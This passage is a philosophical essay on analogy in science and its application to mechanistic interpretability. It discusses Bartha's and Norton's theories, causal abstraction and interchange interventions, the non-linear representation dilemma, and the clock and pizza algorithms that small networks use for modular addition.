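4. Sometimes only a model can supply it.

Light shows how this might work. People had made successful predictions about the frequencies of sounds long before anyone measured the frequency of light. If light is modelled on sound, that success gives physicists some initial reason to rely on the term "frequency of light" in their predictions. They would have no such model to support a quantity invented to behave like frequency until a certain date and like something else afterwards.

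The argument depends on its second premise, and there is a good reason to reject that premise. Entrenchment is a fact about how people have talked, and it is not obvious why that should be a guide to what emeralds are like. A new predicate also soon builds up its own record and no longer depends on the model. A defender of Roper can accept this last point, since the predicate still depended on the model when the first evidence came in.

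Goodman's puzzle is more realistic for networks than for emeralds. Suppose a researcher has tested 500 pairs of numbers and found that a network adds their angles. A rival hypothesis is that it adds angles for those 500 pairs and uses memorised answers for the rest. Networks do memorise answers, so she can't dismiss this hypothesis just because it sounds as odd as "grue". If there are only 3,481 possible pairs, she can test them all. But a language model accepts any text, so she has to extend her description to inputs she hasn't tried, and she needs a reason to prefer one description over another.

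### Bartha and Norton

Paul Bartha's test for whether an analogy makes a hypothesis plausible begins with the source, the case we already understand. For example, the source might be the fact that, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. The hypothesis would then be that, of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, starts from a proof of the result for rectangles. If the sides $x$ and $y$ add up to a constant $c$, the area is $x(c-x)$, and calculus shows that this is greatest when $x = c/2$. The proof uses a formula for the area, a formula for the perimeter, the fact that the perimeter is fixed, and a theorem about maximum values. Boxes have a counterpart for each of these, so the conjecture about cubes deserves attention before anyone has proved it. (It is true.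 A box with sides 4, 4 and 4 has a volume of 64, while one with sides 3, 4 and 5 has a volume of 60.)

Bartha calls the connection within the source the prior association, which here is the proof. Its critical factors are the features it requires. The analogy passes his test if we know that at least one critical factor has a counterpart in the target, and we don't know that any critical factor lacks one. The conclusion is then plausible, meaning worth investigating, though it may be far from probable.

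We can apply this to the clock. A clock face adds hours correctly because the hours are evenly spaced around a circle and moving the hand adds one angle to another. Once researchers had found the circle in a network, they had evidence for one critical factor and none against the other, so it was plausible that the network added angles. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared to a pizza lacked the second factor, so the inference was wrong for those networks.

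Bartha justifies the test by a principle of symmetry: if two problems might be essentially the same, they might have essentially the same solution. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he concedes that the test may be too vague or too permissive. A researcher who knows only that a network uses a circle could compare it with a clock, a compass or a colour wheel, and all three comparisons might pass. Bartha has to reply that a pass commits her to very little.

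Norton thinks the search for such tests is a mistake. He begins with the simplest schema, which infers from one similarity between two things that they share another. This schema permits false conclusions, such as that whales, like fish, have gills. Hesse and Bartha added requirements, but he argues that applying them always requires judgement at the decisive point, because no general rule determines which relations are causal or how to weigh similarities against differences. Yet scientists do make good inferences by analogy. Norton concludes that particular facts about both systems support these inferences, and he calls such a fact the "fact of analogy".

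His best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope Galileo saw points of light on the dark side of the line between day and night. They grew and then joined the bright part, just as the sun lights up mountain tops on Earth before it reaches the plains. The fact of analogy is that in both places straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows. If a point at a distance $d$ beyond the line is already lit, and the moon's radius is $R$, then it must stand at a height of

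$$h = \sqrt{R^2 + d^2} - R$$

above the surface. Galileo put the highest mountains at about four miles. The calculation uses the moon and the sun's rays, and the Earth does not appear in it. Norton remarks that Galileo could as well have thought of a person turning towards a lantern in a dark room, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face.

He also describes how physicists in the 1930s compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, with an energy proportional to the drop's surface area. The volume of a nucleus is proportional to $A$, the number of protons and neutrons in it, so its surface area should be proportional to $A^{2/3}$, and the physicists posited a surface energy in the same proportion. The electric repulsion among the nucleus's $Z$ protons works against the surface tension. On this model a nucleus becomes unstable when $Z^2/A$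 reaches about 42, and uranium-238, at 35.6, is not far below. When John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf assessed the model, they listed likenesses and differences, much as Hesse would have done. They then derived the model's predictions and compared them with measurements, rather than trying to weigh one list against the other. The predictions agreed well with measurements for the limit of stability and badly for the energies of excited nuclei.

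Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal logic of analogy, and says he never meant to offer one. His objection is that scientists often have no fact of analogy when they make the inference. The nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no independent reason to think that spectral lines behave like musical notes, which was what they were trying to find out. Someone who guesses that the cube is the largest box does not first prove a theorem for any number of dimensions. If she had that theorem, she would not need the analogy with the rectangle. Archaeologists who interpret ancient rock art by comparing it with images made by the San people of southern Africa cannot state a general law about such images that is both plausible and strong enough to support the interpretation. Norton's theory would leave all these inferences without support.

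Norton can reply that this verdict is right for some of them. His theory allows the fact of analogy to be a conjecture, but a conjecture without support is a guess, and the tuning-fork analogy did turn out to be wrong. Bartha can answer that researchers have to choose which guesses to test, and that some guesses are better choices than others even when they turn out to be wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about finished explanations. Bartha accepts that in nearly every case where an analogy turns out to be right, scientists eventually find a fact that covers both source and target. Hempel's argument led to the same conclusion. Joseph Agassi drew a harsher one, which Gamboa's *In Defense of Analogical Reasoning* presents as a dilemma: either an analogical argument is too vague to establish anything, or we can replace it with a better argument without an analogy. Gamboa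 answers that some scientific models have no satisfactory replacement. Bartha's examples suggest instead that a replacement may exist but come too late to help with the inquiry.

### Experiments on a stand-in

Even when scientists know the fact of analogy, they may still need the source. Engineers who want to know how fast a hot gas in a tube loses heat can use the Reynolds analogy, $f/8 = St$, where $f$ measures the friction between gas and tube and $St$ the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so they measure it and calculate the rate of heat transfer. As Norton points out, the equation is only a rough approximation for turbulent gases, and it fails for liquids. Engineers who know the equation still have to measure friction, because they can't calculate heat transfer from it without a value for friction.

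In 2017 Radek Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg went further, arguing that experiments on fluids can provide evidence about black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes give off faint radiation, which nobody can hope to detect from an actual black hole. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing faster than sound should trap sound waves as a black hole traps light, and that the equations for the two cases match. Physicists have since built such "dumb holes" in the laboratory. Dardashti and colleagues argued that if a dumb hole gives off the counterpart of Hawking's radiation, this is evidence that black holes radiate too, given the match between the equations and some further assumptions.

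Their argument avoids a difficulty that ordinary analogies face. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$ if

$$\Pr(H \mid E \cdot K) > \Pr(H \mid K),$$

where $K$ is everything we already know. The likenesses in an ordinary analogical argument are usually part of $K$, so mentioning them again should not change any probabilities. An experiment on a dumb hole provides something new to put in the place of $E$.

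According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Crowther and colleagues objected that nobody knows whether the equations used to derive Hawking radiation describe black holes. An experiment on a fluid tests the equations for the fluid. Dardashti and colleagues regard confirmation by such experiments as different from ordinary analogical argument, so the lack of known similarities may not worry them. But they still need a reason to think the equations apply to black holes, and the experiment does not provide one.

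A researcher who has a network's weights is in a much better position than an astronomer, because she can experiment on the network itself instead of experimenting on a clock and hoping that the result carries over. A small network is closer to a dumb hole when researchers study it because a large language model is too complicated. If they assume that both use the same mechanism, experiments on the small network may support claims about the large model. They can usually test that assumption in the large model, as others have done by looking for the clock mechanism in language models. Only people without access to the large model's weights have to rely on the small network, and Crowther's objection then applies to them too.

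### Understanding as a skill

All these arguments concern what analogies contribute to evidence. Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, disagrees with Hempel about understanding. In a 2005 paper with Dennis Dieks, and in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argued that scientists understand phenomena only through theories that they are able to use. One sign of this ability is seeing, without exact calculation, what a theory implies in a given situation. For example, if we heat a gas in a sealed container, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Someone who can reason like this understands the kinetic theory in a way that someone who can only recite its equations does not.

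Hempel would say that this is psychology, since whether a derivation is correct does not depend on who can follow it. De Regt replied that scientists have to construct derivations by deciding which features of a situation to leave out and which approximations to make, and they have no rule for deciding. If explaining takes skill, a theory that nobody has the skill to use explains nothing to anyone, even if it is true. De Regt also distinguished this skill from the feeling of having understood, which people can get from a bad explanation.

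On this view, familiarity matters only insofar as it helps people use a theory. Kelvin could reason well with springs and wheels, while Duhem's French readers found them a hindrance. De Regt can say that each side had the right tools for its training. The clock helps a person who can make predictions from it, but someone fluent in trigonometry can make the same predictions from the formula. So de Regt's argument supports the claim that people need an explanation in a form they can use, but it does not show that the form must be an analogy.

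### From likeness to classification

The heart is literally a pump, because a pump is something that moves a fluid by mechanical force, and the heart does that. It does not matter that most of the pumps people build are made of metal or plastic. The classification is useful because what we know about pumps in general applies to the heart. For example, a pump with a leaking valve delivers less fluid at each stroke, and so does a heart.

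Galileo's argument ended in the same way. Norton describes it as driven less by analogy than by "subsumption of the moon into a larger class of illuminated bodies". The Earth and the moon both belong to that class, and neither is the model for the other. Hempel made a similar distinction between Kelvin's springs and the kinetic theory of gases.

A statement such as "the network adds like a clock" can also turn from an analogy into a classification. At first it may have very little content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* reports Ronald Giere's point that a claim of similarity is empty until somebody specifies in which respects and to what degree. Researchers therefore have to define the procedure without mentioning clocks, for instance as "represent each number as an angle, add the angles, and read off the number at the resulting angle". They also have to specify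 which activations represent the angles and for which inputs the claim should hold. If the network then passes the tests, including interventions on those activations, it runs the same procedure as a clock.

A definition of "adding like a clock" is too loose if it requires only the right sum modulo 59, because every network that has learned the task meets it and we learn nothing about how the network adds. It is too strict if it requires a moving hand, because no network has one. A good definition lets us infer something we did not put into it, as we can infer from "pump" what a leaking valve will do. For the network, we might infer which wrong answer it will give when a researcher changes one of its angles.

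Often only part of an analogy becomes a literal description. Physicists compare a nucleus to a drop of liquid, and it is literally true, to a good approximation, that the energy of a nucleus includes a term proportional to $A^{2/3}$. The rest of the comparison remains an analogy, which physicists can still use to look for further likenesses. Similarly, if a researcher has found possible moves but no scores in a game-playing network, it is literally true that the network represents several moves, but "it searches" remains an analogy.

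## Formal results on matching a network to a known algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general definition of when a network literally runs a procedure such as "add the angles". Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Like Hempel's account of analogy, it requires two systems to match in form, but it also requires them to respond in the same way to interventions.

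### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose we think that a network adds three numbers by working out $(a+b)+c$. We first write this algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each:

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c.$$

Intervening on the model means replacing one equation with a fixed value. For instance, we might set $S$ to 9 and leave the equation for $Y$ unchanged.

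The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. A map between the two models assigns a group of activations to $S$ and specifies which patterns of those activations count as $S = 9$.

We then test the map with an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which we use the algorithm to predict the result. Take (1,2,3) as the base input and (4,5,6) as the source input. In the algorithm, the source input gives $S = 9$, and inserting that 9 into the run on the base input gives an output of $9 + 3 = 12$. We do the same in the network by recording the activations assigned to $S$ during the run on (4,5,6) and copying them into the run on (1,2,3). If the map is right, this should change the output of a network that adds correctly from 6 to 12.

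| Output after the swap | What the copied activations seem to carry |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | the sum $a+b$, as the algorithm requires |
| 6 | nothing that the rest of the network uses |
| 9 | only one of the three numbers |
| 15 | the total of all three numbers |

One pass is weak evidence. A network that computes $a+(b+c)$ would also output 12 if we copied its value for $b+c$, because $1 + 11 = 12$. So would a network that computes $(a+c)+b$ if we copied its value for $a+c$, because $10 + 2 = 12$. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The source input (10,0,0) is more informative because $(a+b)+c$ then predicts 13, $a+(b+c)$ predicts 1, and $(a+c)+b$ predicts 12.

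Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy. If $X$ is the set of possible inputs, the score for $S$ is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \,\in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Alg}(b;\, S \leftarrow S_s) = \text{Net}(b;\, h \leftarrow h_s)\big],$$

where $h$ stands for the activations assigned to $S$, and $S_s$ and $h_s$ are the values that $S$ and $h$ take on the source input $s$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each agreement and 0 otherwise. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, treats the score as a graded measure, so that a network can match an algorithm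 approximately.

A perfect score is possible even if the copied activations carry $a$ and $b$ separately, as a 4 and a 5, and the network adds them only later. The map would then have to count "4 and 5", "3 and 6" and every other pair that sums to 9 as $S = 9$, so the map would be doing the addition before the network does. The swaps alone would not reveal this, but we could find out by checking whether (4,5) and (3,6) produce the same activations.

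### Maps without limits

Since one neuron may respond to several things, a variable such as $S$ often has no neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with a method called distributed alignment search. A reversible function $\phi$ turns a layer's activations into the same number of new variables. Researchers assign some of these to $S$, swap them, and convert the result back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$. They use a program to adjust $\phi$, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

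Researchers have usually allowed only linear functions here, which in effect rotate the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

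1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations of that layer would make the network give that output.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
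5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof constructs $\phi$ step by step. Because the inputs are countable and each produces different activations, $\phi$ can produce new variables that each identify the whole input. The variable assigned to $S$ then determines $a+b$ simply because it determines $a$, $b$ and $c$.

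Swapping this variable gives a combination that no ordinary run produces, in which one variable identifies (4,5,6) and the others identify (1,2,3). Nothing so far determines where $\phi^{-1}$ should send this combination, so Sutter and colleagues could send it to activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. They made the same kind of choice for every other swap. This makes $\phi$ a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and its perfect score is no evidence about how the network adds. Sutter and colleagues describe it as "a form of extreme overfitting".

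### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers met this problem long before. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can know the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, but not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, three stones can have the same structure as a grandmother, a mother and a daughter. Saying that some relation among the stones has this structure tells us only that there are at least three stones.

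Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so we can call its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B. By this labelling, the rock has run the machine's program. A rock has no suitable inputs and outputs. For programs that have them, Putnam concluded that an object runs every program whose input-output behaviour it shares. Sutter and colleagues' theorem has nearly the same form, and their fifth assumption corresponds to Putnam's condition about behaviour.

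David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A system runs a program only if it would also have gone from A to B under other circumstances. Chalmers saw that an object containing a timer and a dial could still meet this condition for any machine without inputs. He therefore added that when a program's state has several parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the program requires.

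Interchange interventions test conditionals of the kind Chalmers wanted, so we can't dismiss a match that passes these tests as a mere relabelling of one run. But the function $\phi$ in Sutter and colleagues' proof also passes all of them, so testing conditionals does not solve the problem by itself. Their construction falls short of Chalmers's other requirement, that separate variables correspond to separate parts of the system. Its variables are separate only after $\phi$ has mixed all the neurons in a layer, and the network itself need not have a separate part for $S$. Anyone who wants to use Chalmers's reply has to decide how much mixing is allowed before something no longer counts as a part.

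### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable $\phi$ exists, but a program might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with three kinds of $\phi$: one that left the neurons unchanged, a linear one, and a non-linear one that was a small neural network.

Their first task takes four short lists of numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The answer is "true" if $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ are both true or both false. They trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons on this task, and tested whether the networks worked out the two equalities first and then compared them. With a linear $\phi$, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer holds the two intermediate results in a usable form. With the non-linear $\phi$, the score was close to perfect in every layer. Even in untrained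 networks with random weights, the best non-linear maps scored over 80%, on a task where guessing gets about half the answers right.

Sutter and colleagues then used Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second person named does the giving. The largest model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a non-linear $\phi$ gave almost perfect scores at every stage, including before training. The two smallest models never learned the task, but $\phi$ still matched them to the algorithm. When they repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starts, they found no good match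 for one of them, possibly because they had not trained $\phi$ well enough.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are also more worrying in practice, because a researcher could find such a map with ordinary methods and modest computing power and report that an untrained model keeps track of who gives what to whom.

One candidate algorithm for the equality task, which copies $x_1$ and uses it later, was harder to match. Its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of $\phi$, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues gave the search only 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, the non-linear $\phi$ scored over 99% on those same examples by memorising them, which it could not do with the larger set.

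### Two search strategies, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network, a property they call identifiability. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

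Méloux and colleagues distinguished two strategies. In the first, "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value is 1 when the neuron's activation is above some threshold. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

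In the second strategy, "what-then-where", researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in the example of adding three numbers. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. They found 159 ways of assigning the gates to neurons that scored a perfect 1 on interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list in full the algorithms that passed, which were four out of 56 candidates. Two of the four are

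$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big).$$

They fit the same pairs of neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's two values we call 1. In the same network, one neuron counts as an OR gate under one reading and as a copy of its first input under another. The two gates give the same value on every input the network can receive, because the combination of values that would separate them never reaches that neuron.

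Other disagreements are real. A neuron in the second hidden layer of that network is least active when exactly one input is 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when both are 1. If we put the threshold between the lower two levels, the neuron signals that the inputs are equal. If we put it between the upper two, it signals that both inputs are 1. Each reading fits a different consistent account of how the circuit computes XOR. I think the disagreement comes from requiring every variable to be 0 or 1, when the neuron has three levels. A researcher studying a large model can make the same mistake without noticing, because she also has to choose in advance what kind of variables to look for.

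As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem, but a claim that they don't needs an explanation of why it would disappear.

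The assignments found by the second strategy largely meet Chalmers's requirements. Each variable has its own neurons, and interventions on them have the right effects. Chalmers designed these requirements to rule out the claim that a rock runs every program, and he never claimed that a system runs only one.

### Which matches should count?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. These have too little freedom to store a table of answers, and one experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that they can pick out the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)" and another to compute "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)", which is equivalent by the distributive law of logic. They used a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) that trains a network to pass interchange interventions for a chosen algorithm,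 so they knew which algorithm each network followed. With a linear $\phi$, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in the second layer, but the two networks scored only about 75% and 65% on each other's algorithms. With a non-linear $\phi$, each matched both algorithms almost equally well.

However, a linear map can find only what the network stores linearly, and nobody has shown that networks store everything that way. A researcher can restrict the map and risk missing a real mechanism, or lift the restriction and find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the map also would not rule out the many explanations of the XOR networks, since those used the neurons just as they were.

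A second proposal is to prefer simpler maps and algorithms. As Pythia's training went on, simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm, so needing a complicated map is a warning sign. But researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. They faced the same choice with probes, which are small programs trained to read information out of a network's activations, and never settled on an answer. Choosing between algorithms by their simplicity is no easier. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. What counts as simple also depends on which terms we start with, as Goodman's "grue" illustrates.

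Testing a map on new inputs catches some failures, if the inputs differ in the right way from those used to train the map. The maps for untrained Pythia models had passed a test on sentences absent from $\phi$'s training data, but those sentences contained familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model with names that were also absent from that data, the trained version still matched the algorithm but the untrained version no longer did. This is good evidence that the trained model has something the untrained one lacks, but it doesn't show that we have the right algorithm. In the experiment with the two recipes, the non-linear maps for the wrong recipe also worked on new examples. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are hardly any new ones to test.

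We can also ask whether an algorithm predicts the network's mistakes. Suppose our adding network has learned to treat $4+5$ as 10. If it computes $(a+b)+c$, it should be wrong by one whenever $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, whatever $c$ is. If it computes $a+(b+c)$, the same mistake in adding $b$ and $c$ would instead make it wrong by one whenever $b = 4$ and $c = 5$. Two algorithms that always give the right answer can therefore predict different patterns of error when one of their steps is faulty.

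The usual score can hide this evidence because it measures agreement with a perfect algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. When this happens, the map has probably improved on the network instead of describing it. A better test would penalise an explanation for giving the right answer where the network gives the wrong one. But this test would reveal little about networks that rarely make mistakes, such as the XOR networks, and it requires us to guess which step is faulty.

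### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard that covers a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of data, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer, $\mathbf{s}_i$, closely match the network's actual activations, $\mathbf{x}_i$.

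This definition can settle the question that interchange interventions left open about the sum $a+b$. If the activations depend only on the sum, they should be the same for (4,5) and (3,6). If the network still represents the two numbers separately, the activations will differ, and the explanation will be less faithful even though it passed every swap. Under this definition, it is also better to describe the neuron in the XOR network by its three levels, because neither two-valued reading implies all three.

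Faithfulness in this sense is not enough for a good explanation, since a complete copy of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out such a copy by requiring explanations to compress what they describe in a way that helps people understand it, which again raises the question of how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. They also hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned. They could be right even though Méloux and colleagues found thousands of candidates, since current tests may be too weak to identify the correct one.

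### How far a match supports an analogy

A match found with a restricted map, and confirmed on inputs that really are new, shows that some part of the network affects the output as a variable in the algorithm would, and lets us predict the results of further swaps. This is enough for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control what a network does. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that are built on different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

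A successful match doesn't establish that the network uses this algorithm rather than another. To claim that, a researcher has to name the rival algorithms and find a test that distinguishes them, as we did when we replaced (4,5,6) with (10,0,0). A failed match is also limited evidence, because a different map might have succeeded. If a search through linear maps finds no clock in a network, the network may still contain one that the search could not detect.

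None of these definitions mentions a familiar mechanism, as Hempel would have expected, so the clock's familiarity gives it no advantage over an unfamiliar algorithm that passes the same tests.

But researchers have to propose algorithms before they can test them. Méloux and colleagues could list all 56 candidates for XOR, but they know of no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try for larger tasks, where researchers have proposed a few by hand. A familiar mechanism, such as a clock, is an obvious source of candidates. However, a researcher who tests only the clock algorithm and gets a high score may never learn that another algorithm would have scored just as well.

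## Networks that do arithmetic

Small networks that add are the best understood of all trained networks. Researchers have compared them with clocks, pizzas, an ancient theorem and a majority vote. They introduced these comparisons at different stages of the work, and the best known, the clock, came after someone had found the mechanism it describes.

### The circle came before the clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised those sums but got the others wrong. It started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

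Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that activations inside such a network rise and fall at regular intervals as the input number grows. The standard tool for patterns like this is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. When the team applied it to the vectors for the 113 numbers, they found only six waves of any size, and the later layers made real use of only five. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the network does three things for each of the five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$:

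1. It turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into angles, by representing each as the cosine and sine of $w_k$ times the number.
2. It adds the angles, by combining those values into $\cos w_k(a+b)$ and $\sin w_k(a+b)$.
3. It reads off the answer, by giving every candidate $c$ a score of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is 1 when $c$ is right.

The network's total score for $c$ is then roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

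where $\alpha_k$ is the weight it gives to each frequency. It needs several frequencies because one separates the candidates badly. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, since eight steps of $14/113$ of a turn come to $112/113$ of a turn. If we add up all five frequencies with equal weights, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, measuring their effect on the loss, the error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a great deal, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Finally,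 they removed the part of the neuron activations that lay along the ten directions for the cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$, and the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

This evidence is unusually strong for the ingredients and the final formula, but weaker for step 2, which requires the network to multiply $\cos w_k a$ by $\cos w_k b$. Nanda and colleagues attributed this step to the attention heads and the neurons together. How much each contributes later became the main point in dispute.

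Their paper calls the algorithm "Fourier multiplication" and describes it as rotation about a circle. Zhong and colleagues named it the clock later that year. So the clock analogy helped other people understand the mechanism and look for it elsewhere, but it was Fourier analysis that led to the discovery. Fourier analysis is a way of describing patterns that mathematicians know well, and using it didn't require anyone to guess beforehand that the network worked like some other machine.

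A tool can also shape what people find. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that existing theory about how training selects these waves starts by breaking the weights into waves, and so assumes that waves are relevant. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data. The objection is fair against theories of training, but it does not weaken the evidence from the ablations. Removing the five waves ruined the network's answers, which would not have happened if the waves had been an artefact of the Fourier transform.

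### Adding numbers inside a pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always got the same weight. Model B had ordinary attention. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which they thought ordinary attention supplied. Yet Model A also placed its numbers on circles and got every sum right.

"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes that Model A works with the midpoint between the two numbers. We can try this on an ordinary clock dial, with 0 at 0° and 30° for each hour.

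| Inputs | Answer | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre (edge = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The midpoints for the answer 1 lie on a line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The region closest to a line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, so the network only has to find which pair of slices the midpoint is in. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer's angle, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. A network can double an angle without multiplying anything, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

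The last two rows of the table show a weakness. When two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. The pizza's score for a candidate $c$ is therefore the clock's score with an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and Model A handles these pairs by using several circles. For example, two inputs that differ by 10 are almost opposite on its circle with $k = 3$, where the extra factor is 0.03, but on its circle with $k = 17$ the factor is 0.93. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, Model A got 91.4% right and Model B got 100%.

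The extra factor also gives two ways to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance compares how much the network's scores for correct answers vary among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ with how much they vary overall. A low value means the score depends mainly on the difference, as it would under the pizza algorithm. Model A's value was 0.17 and Model B's was 0.85. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the same small change to either input's vector has the same effect on the output. It should be close to 1 if the network begins by averaging the two vectors, since either change shifts the average equally. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B 0.33.

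In Model A, with one circle isolated at a time, the clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the scores, while the pizza formula accounted for more than 99%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have called 75% a decent match, attributed the rest to noise and missed the mechanism.

Unlike "clock", which names something that actually adds hours, "pizza" contributes only the shape of its slices. We can therefore drop it from the explanation and lose only a helpful picture.

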